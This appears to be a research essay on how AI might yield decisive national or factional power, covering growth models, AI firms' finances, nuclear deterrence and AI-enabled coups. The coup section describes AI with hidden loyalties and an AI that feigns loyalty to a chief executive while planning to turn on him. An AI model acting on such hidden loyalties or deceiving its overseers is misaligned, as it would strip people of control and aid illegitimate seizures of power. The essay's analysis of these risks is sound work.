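A country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. If its share of world output is s, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is s/(1 − s). If the country grows at a yearly rate g and the rest of the world at h, this ratio is multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + h) each year, so its logarithm rises by ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h).

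The United States produces about 25% of world output. If its economy grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, its share would reach 99% in about 24 years. Over that time, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1 to 3 to 99 to 1, a 297-fold increase, by growing about 26% a year (1.30/1.03).

| Leader's annual growth | Growth elsewhere | Years from 25% to 50% of world output | Years from 25% to 99% |
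|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 157 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 71 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 24 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 8.6 |

In the third row, other countries' economies would double over the 24 years, so their people would not become poorer, but the leader's economy would grow about 600-fold.

The first row represents a much smaller effect of AI. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. Even if only one country received this increase, it would need 30 years to produce half of world output.

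The growth rates in the table are fixed, but Forethought expects growth to accelerate. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so even a small initial lead would widen until the largest country produced nearly everything. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

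Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States tried to grow alone with 25% of world output, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. But Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half. A group of allies is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

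Physical bottlenecks would also slow the leader. No country makes every part of the chip supply chain. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more chips. Forethought replies that a leader could separate its economy from the rest of the world's gradually, or accept a temporary loss. Even if output fell to a third everywhere, a country with more than half of the world total would still have more than half. The loss would seem small to a government that expected its economy to double every year, but it would have to accept the loss before knowing whether that growth would happen.

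Forethought's biggest doubt concerns the spread of technology to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. The first robots able to build more robots might then be in Germany or Japan. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks the government might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

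The delay before others adopt the technology determines how far ahead the leader gets. Suppose the American economy doubles every year for two years while other economies grow at 3%, and then all of them double every year. The American share of world output would rise from 25% to 56% and stay there. If the others never adopted the technology, the American share would pass 99% in the ninth year.

As with AI capability, a constant delay keeps widening the income gap if growth keeps accelerating. In the central scenario of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, late adoption of AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

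A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Whether it could do so depends on how quickly it could turn better software into factories, and it would need raw materials and a manufacturing base to begin with.

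Poor countries would find it harder to catch up. In the past they have grown by importing equipment that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel, citing later work by Korinek and Stiglitz, say this source of growth disappears when capital can replace labour. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose the ability to compete, but adds that real-world constraints may complicate the outcome.

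*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs, a leader and a follower. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, wider use helps improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, the follower caught up 20–24% of the time. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39–62% of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

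These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to simulate. One important value determines whether a technology gap widens by itself, which happens whenever the value is positive. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in more than 60% of the simulations. It was also positive in 96% of the cases that reached the 100-fold gap. The other 4% are more surprising, because the leader became dominant without an intelligence explosion, mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, and it leaves out many political responses, such as new alliances.

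### What company finances show

AI companies are growing extremely fast but are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four quarters at $17 billion would equal about 0.05% of world output. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If it stayed at 47%, revenue would reach 1% of world output in about two years, but such growth rarely lasts.

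High revenue has not yet brought reliable profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

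*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases of compute and infrastructure alone at $417 billion. For now, Nvidia, a supplier, is making much larger profits, with net income of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026).

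Investors expect far more from Anthropic in future. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, at $83 a share. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. They fell to $88.91 the next day. The Oxford professor Gerry Tsoukalas told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". A high share price reflects what investors expect and helps a company raise money for chips, but it does not show that the company will dominate.

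### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO gave more people a stake in the company, which set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Pension savers may also gain a stake through index funds (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). This is some evidence against Trammell and Patel's worry that ordinary investors will be unable to buy into the fastest-growing AI companies.

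Yet much of the growth came before the public could buy. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had invested $435 million in Anthropic, and its stake was worth around $7 billion after the IPO, about 16 times as much. Someone who bought at the offer price had gained 7% by the end of the second day. Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of the company, a stake worth more than $300 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

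Investors can own shares in a company without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration document for the offering, states that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, through a single share with no right to profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. Amazon's and Google's shares carry a claim on profits but no general vote, although Zinner notes that suppliers have other contractual rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing.

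*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. At the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic's founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households had a combined net worth of $432 billion. A fall in the share price reversed the order the next day. Federal Reserve data show that the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of American wealth in the second quarter of 2026, a record for a series that began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%. The richest 1% held 22.8% in 1989, so AI cannot explain most of the increase.

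### What employment data show

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

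These results fit an economy in which AI replaces some junior work but most jobs still need people. We can infer little from them about full automation. As long as people do even a few essential tasks that AI cannot, better AI can make their labour more valuable and raise wages. Once AI can do those tasks too, σ could increase sharply and wages could fall. Employment could therefore be stable today and the capital share still become very high later. Equally, a fall in hiring for some junior jobs does not mean that the remaining tasks will soon be automated.

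A more direct warning would be evidence from the physical economy that capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can build more machines without being limited by human labour. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure this. The first country to reach that point could expand its industry without waiting for more workers, and the same factories could make weapons.

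## How could an AI lead become military dominance?

To dominate its rivals by force through a lead in AI, a country would need four things to be true:

1. The lead gives it better weapons or better military planning.
2. It fields them before its rivals catch up.
3. They defeat nuclear retaliation.
4. Its leaders are willing to use them, or to threaten to.

The third premise matters only against rivals with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival at its mercy. The other three premises are enough for subnuclear dominance, which would already be a great deal of power because most countries have no nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage requires all four premises.

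### Better weapons and better planning

Cyber operations are the route closest to what AI already does well. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. A state with such a model might find enough weaknesses in an enemy's networks to disable all the networks at once, along with the enemy's ability to launch cyberattacks in return. Mitre uses the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive edge.

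Defenders can use AI programmers too. A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI could reduce the attacker's current advantage by helping developers remove vulnerabilities before they release software. The danger is greatest while one side has the new AI and the other still depends on old code.

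Autonomous forces could give an advantage through numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the RAND report uses the Lanchester square law, which models battles where every unit can fire at every enemy unit. In this model, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its size. If 300 advanced jets are each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A swarm of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 300 drones left.

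The RAND team thinks nine to one is about the best quality advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an opponent with three times as many units could offset that advantage. A robotic fighter might cost 4.7 times less than a Chinese J-20 jet, so the same budget would buy more than three times as many. This favours whoever can manufacture the most, which may not be the country with the best AI. If the AI leader also had automated factories that doubled its drone force every year, the force would be eight times as large after three years and, by the same law, 64 times as strong. But the law doesn't account for range, bases or surprise, and such rapid growth would need self-expanding industry, which nobody has yet built.

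AI could also speed up weapons research. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the paper acknowledges that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Sensors also need testing at sea, which better software can shorten but not eliminate.

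Better planning by AI might produce a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive but prove harmful several steps later. If one side's AI can plan ten steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that the second cannot foresee. The advantage would be small until the first side's AI could plan further ahead than the depth of a typical trap, and could then grow quickly.

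The first premise is plausible on all of these routes, but it is much less clear that any of them would give the leader a large enough advantage to overwhelm another great power.

### Fielding them before rivals catch up

Military equipment changes slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. This could leave a defender unable to respond to a sudden breakthrough, but it would also delay an AI leader that needed new submarines, satellites or missiles to exploit one.

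A lead of a few months would therefore help most with activities that need no new hardware, such as cyberattacks and the analysis of intelligence that a state has already collected. Rivals might also not notice these activities. If the leader instead covered the ocean floor with sensors or filled orbit with interceptors, rivals would see this and have time to respond.

Armed forces must also learn to use the AI they have. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI was like someone facing a feast with their jaw wired shut. Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, told the Senate that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

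The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a broader version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, throughout their economies. In his view, this depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. Japan later led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, but it never overtook the United States, which made wider use of computers.

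If AI follows this pattern, a country with the best model could still lose to a country that puts a slightly worse one into every factory and army unit. But in Ding's cases, adoption took decades and people had to do the work. AI that can do engineers' work could help install itself. Ding's argument is also about long-run economic power, so it does not rule out a country gaining a military advantage from a single weapon before others have it.

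### What the American military uses now

In July 2025, the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it build AI into national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A year later, the Pentagon's own AI portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

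ChatGPT became available to the US military for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had engaged the companies more than 13 months earlier, a delay far longer than the usual gap between leading AI developers.

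The Pentagon also uses frontier models in classified systems. In September, after a dispute with Anthropic, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks, and it had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In November it renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but left the office's mission unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

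The American military has adopted frontier AI widely and can replace one supplier with another fairly quickly. But the number of users is weak evidence of military advantage, because someone who drafts memos with a chatbot counts as much as someone who plans a campaign with it.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. As long as a country has this ability, even a much richer and better-armed rival cannot safely invade it.

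In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could end the protection that nuclear deterrence provides. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the systems that order retaliation, or intercept the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable, though they think very rapid AI progress could change that.

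In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a rival has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader in AI could then pursue several huge projects at once, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for its defences.

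Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and the submarines are quiet by design. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale points out that satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and that laser sensors can find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that only underwater drones could track submarines continuously.

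Winter-Levy replies that this would take an enormous number of drones, many of them in waters the defender patrols. The defender could jam the drones' signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

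**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Finding them suits AI better, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Even an approximate location would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. However, the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites.

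AI could also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes such a system, which the RAND researcher Edward Geist calls a "fog of war machine". It might coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and time real movements to fall between satellite passes. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report adds that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This gives the defender only limited protection, because approximate answers to NP-hard problems are often good enough. The attacker's more basic problem is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

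**Missile defence.** A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia or China and the United States. In that time, a defence might have to track hundreds of warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in by agents beforehand.

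Pimpale's case depends on making defence cheaper than offence. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, building a shield would make sense. But that would require a hundredfold fall in cost, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Cheap decoys would then give offence the cost advantage again.

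The financial accounts Pimpale cites for two rocket companies also make a tenfold saving look difficult. Research and administration make up 49–69% of their spending, so even if AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he thinks is possible because much of a component's price covers design and testing.

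**Command systems.** An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems. AI-assisted hacking might disable early warning or delay messages long enough for other attacks to succeed. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible route and the hardest to assess.

But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and an attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking war. Retaliation may not need a working command system either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

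The political scientist James Fearon argues more firmly, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AGI will not make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the task is so complex and no one can rehearse it. His argument is persuasive for a lead of months or a few years. It is weaker if the leader gains decades' worth of science and industrial growth while its rival makes no progress, because the rival's low-tech countermeasures were designed for weapons and sensors that people can foresee today.

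### How reliable a disarming strike must be

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per warhead, it is about 82%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker could miss only about one warhead in 20,000 on average.

Missile defence helps an attacker more when combined with a first strike than it would alone. If the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, the attacker has a 13% chance of escaping retaliation. Intercepting nine-tenths of any surviving warheads raises that chance to 82%, because each of the original 200 then has only a one in a thousand chance of getting through. Without the first strike, the same defence would let through about 20 of the 200.

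These figures assume that each warhead survives or is lost independently of the others, but if a submarine carrying 20 warheads sinks, all 20 are lost. The last column of the table shows the figures if all 200 warheads are on ten submarines.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance none survives (independent) | Chance none survives (ten submarines) |
|---|---|---|---|
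| 99% | 2 | 13% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% | 99.9% |

Grouping the warheads makes an attacker far more likely to destroy all of them, but the average number that survive stays the same because each submarine that escapes carries 20 warheads. Defenders therefore have a reason to spread their weapons across many vehicles of different types.

Correlated failures can also hurt the attacker. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the defender has fooled the attacker's whole tracking system. The chance of complete success is then at most 95%, however good the weapons are, and if the deception works, most of the arsenal may survive. The attacker could not reliably estimate that 5%, because the deception would be designed to escape its notice.

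Strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike must destroy an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could make partial success much easier, so it might embolden a government that favours damage limitation even if a complete disarming strike never becomes reliable.

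### Would the leader use its advantage?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a leader must value victory for a first strike to break even. The required value is V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If we ignore I, a 13% chance of success requires a prize worth about six and a half times the damage from retaliation. At 82%, the prize need be worth only about a fifth of that damage, though even a fifth is enormous if retaliation would destroy several cities.

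The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which it expects no such restraint because the loser could not retaliate. But it assumes that AGI brings total domination, and it is disputed whether this would hold against a nuclear power.

According to Winter-Levy, American leaders during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Some prominent people disagreed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union.

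American leaders also lacked the means to dominate. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself bring surrender, and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

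The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American leaders also did not know how long the monopoly would last. In September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier.

The analogy understates the difficulty for an AI leader in one way and overstates it in another. The task would be much harder today because America's main rivals have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none for most of this period. But an AI leader might have many tools and produce them quickly, rather than relying on a single, scarce weapon like the bomb. Pimpale thinks that with accurate, low-yield warheads, a disarming strike could kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken one of the strongest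 moral restraints on launching one.

An AI leader may not be able to get its way by threats alone. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that nuclear threats usually fail against a country that can retaliate, because carrying them out would be irrational and the target therefore has little reason to believe them. Wealth does not solve this problem, since the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but still cannot make it give up what it cares about most. Technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan either, even though its opponents there had no nuclear weapons.

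Rivals may react long before a disarming strike is possible. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that countries will disagree about how it changes the balance of power. A government that feared losing its arsenal might consider a preventive war. It might also build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or keep them on the hair-trigger alert that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns about. These precautions would make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if a disarming strike remained impossible.

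## Could a small group take over a state, and what would stop it?

Even a country that leads the world in AI could lose its government to a few of its citizens. In an AI-enabled coup, people illegitimately seize control of a state by using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. The people behind it might be generals, the head of an AI company, or a president lawfully in office.

### Why rulers need other people

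Every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers to collect taxes and police the streets, and loses power when enough of them stop obeying. Even dictators have to consider which orders these people will carry out.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how military coups succeed. Tom Davidson of Forethought summarised Singh's argument in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore need to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. They typically seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and count on nobody daring to contradict the claim.

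Suppose an officer loses 10 points for being on the losing side and gains 2 points for defending the constitution, whoever wins. The officer does better by joining the coup once its chance of success passes 60%. If all officers reason this way, an army that unanimously prefers the old government may still abandon it, because each officer thinks the others already have. A tenth of the army can then carry out a successful coup if the other nine-tenths never discover that they agree with one another.

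Control of the army is not always enough to hold power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became very unpopular. Because it needed the rest of society to keep the country running, it handed power back. He thinks very capable AI would weaken this check, since a regime could use it to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

Plotters also have to keep their plans secret while they recruit. If each recruit has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others, a plot with 100 recruits has a 13% chance of staying secret, while one with 10 recruits has an 82% chance. AI that did the work of the other 90 people would remove most of the danger of exposure, unless it refused to help or reported the plot. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a thousand copies offer much less protection than a thousand people who each decide for themselves.

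### Military coups and executive coups

In a military coup, officers remove the government suddenly, by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting leader dismantles the checks on their own office, usually over several years, so it is often unclear exactly when democracy ended. The leader might fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then change the law to give the executive more power.

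Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The outcome was uncertain for much of that time. Opponents briefly detained President Hugo Chávez in 2002, for instance, but he returned to office and continued to concentrate power.

Mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups. They look less resistant to executive coups, and Davidson cites Hungary as a recent case of an elected government gradually removing checks on itself. He thinks AI could help such a leader in two ways. A leader with better AI than their opponents could out-plan them in the long contest over courts, elections and public opinion. The leader would also need fewer human supporters, and so would spend less effort finding justifications they would accept.

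The armed forces are the most extreme case. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, so they would probably refuse to help a president carry out an executive coup. Davidson thinks that if robots replaced the soldiers, it might be legal under current law to program the robots simply to obey the president as commander-in-chief.

No country is close to replacing its soldiers with robots, but much of what officials do is desk work, which AI can take over much sooner. A government could use AI to choose whom to audit, prosecute or watch long before it had a robot army. An executive coup depends more on these decisions than on soldiers, so elected leaders are probably a greater early danger than generals.

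### How AI could replace supporters

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to the leaders of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities. They consider the risk of such coups about as important as the risk of AI seizing power for itself, but much more neglected.

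**Loyalty to leaders.** Replacing staff with AI that simply obeys the person in charge could strengthen a president or chief executive without any hacking or deception. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the most obvious arrangement would give an AI project's governing board the final say over what its AI obeys, including when the written rules are unclear. A government department that bought AI workers could easily make the same choice. This is the risk most likely to arise by accident, because organisations usually want staff who follow instructions.

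**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. It could let someone with no official authority over the army control part of it. Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of military AI systems might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, for much the same reason that a small part of a human army can win.

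Anyone who tried to take over a state with AI would run a serious risk that the AI would turn on them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, points out in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* that an AI system loyal to the chief executive would look the same from the outside as one that was using him and would later turn on him. He could not inspect its goals any better than the people he was deceiving could. This might deter a careful person, but someone who feared losing power anyway might still take the chance.

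**Exclusive access.** A small group could also gain an advantage from sole access to the most capable AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) considers a company that develops far better AI than anyone else and keeps it for internal use. Its leaders might be able to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. If the company sold its AI instead, the police and the armed forces could come to depend on it for protection against other AI.

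A few people could also take over without breaking the law, by using better AI to make decisions faster than anyone else can review them. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, as doubting that checks and balances which evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. For example, a court that takes a year to hear a case offers little protection if an administration can rewrite its policy every day.

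There is much less evidence that AI can win political struggles than that it can write software. When AXRP's host asked Davidson about the evidence, he began with recent studies of persuasion, including one that compared upvotes for AI and human comments on Reddit. Winning upvotes is very different from defeating a supreme court, so the argument rests mostly on how capable AI will become.

### How likely is it?

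In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control intend. Someone who thought superintelligence was 80% likely this century, and that alignment was 50% likely to be solved if superintelligence arrived, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. They would then add any risk from cases where either condition fails.

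The number comes from intuitive guesses, partly combined through a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. nonplus gives wide ranges for it. Heads of government account for more than half of the risk. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

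The 23% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An autocrat whose country overtook the democracies would already control a state, so would not need a coup. A coup in one country would not count toward the 23% if other countries stayed independent.

Members of the AI Futures Project guessed that there is a 2–20% chance of a company's chief executive using AI to become a dictator, if AI itself does not take over first. They thought the chance would be higher with small groups included. Their essay also tells a fictional story with stronger assumptions: alignment succeeds, confidently checking an AI system's goals remains harder than setting them, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is hungry for power. They acknowledge some tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to be sure a system has been given the right goals without being able to check them.

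The 8% estimate falls within the 2–20% range, but this is weak support for either estimate, because the outcomes and conditions differ and the two groups do not work independently. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's work on coups and thanked all three *AI-enabled coups* authors for their comments.

Some readers thought the story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* made the takeover look too easy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy guessed that subtle political manipulation, such as adjusting social media algorithms, would multiply the odds of success by at most ten, for example from 1:1,000 to 1:100. The commenter had little confidence in this guess and noted that an AI system loyal to the executive could do harm in many other ways.

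Much of the disagreement over these numbers comes from differing views on whether a single AI developer will get far ahead and whether governments will notice in time to stop an ambitious chief executive. A developer's lead matters because several companies at the same level could expose or resist one another.

### Rules for AI behaviour

Published rules for AI behavior guard mainly against AI that is openly loyal to leaders. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. No instruction can override this, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. The company argues, much as Singh and Davidson do, that power grabs have needed the cooperation of many people, and that Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse.

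The autumn 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding people's participation in civic processes. These rules cover some methods a would-be autocrat might use, whereas Anthropic's ban is aimed at the seizure of power itself.

Publishing such rules lets outsiders object to them and compare them with what the models do. But a company can rewrite its rules, and they may not apply to every model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. A model tuned for military use, or an internal one without the usual restrictions, could be more useful in a coup than the public version. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that every sufficiently powerful model, including those used only internally, should have to follow the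 published rules.

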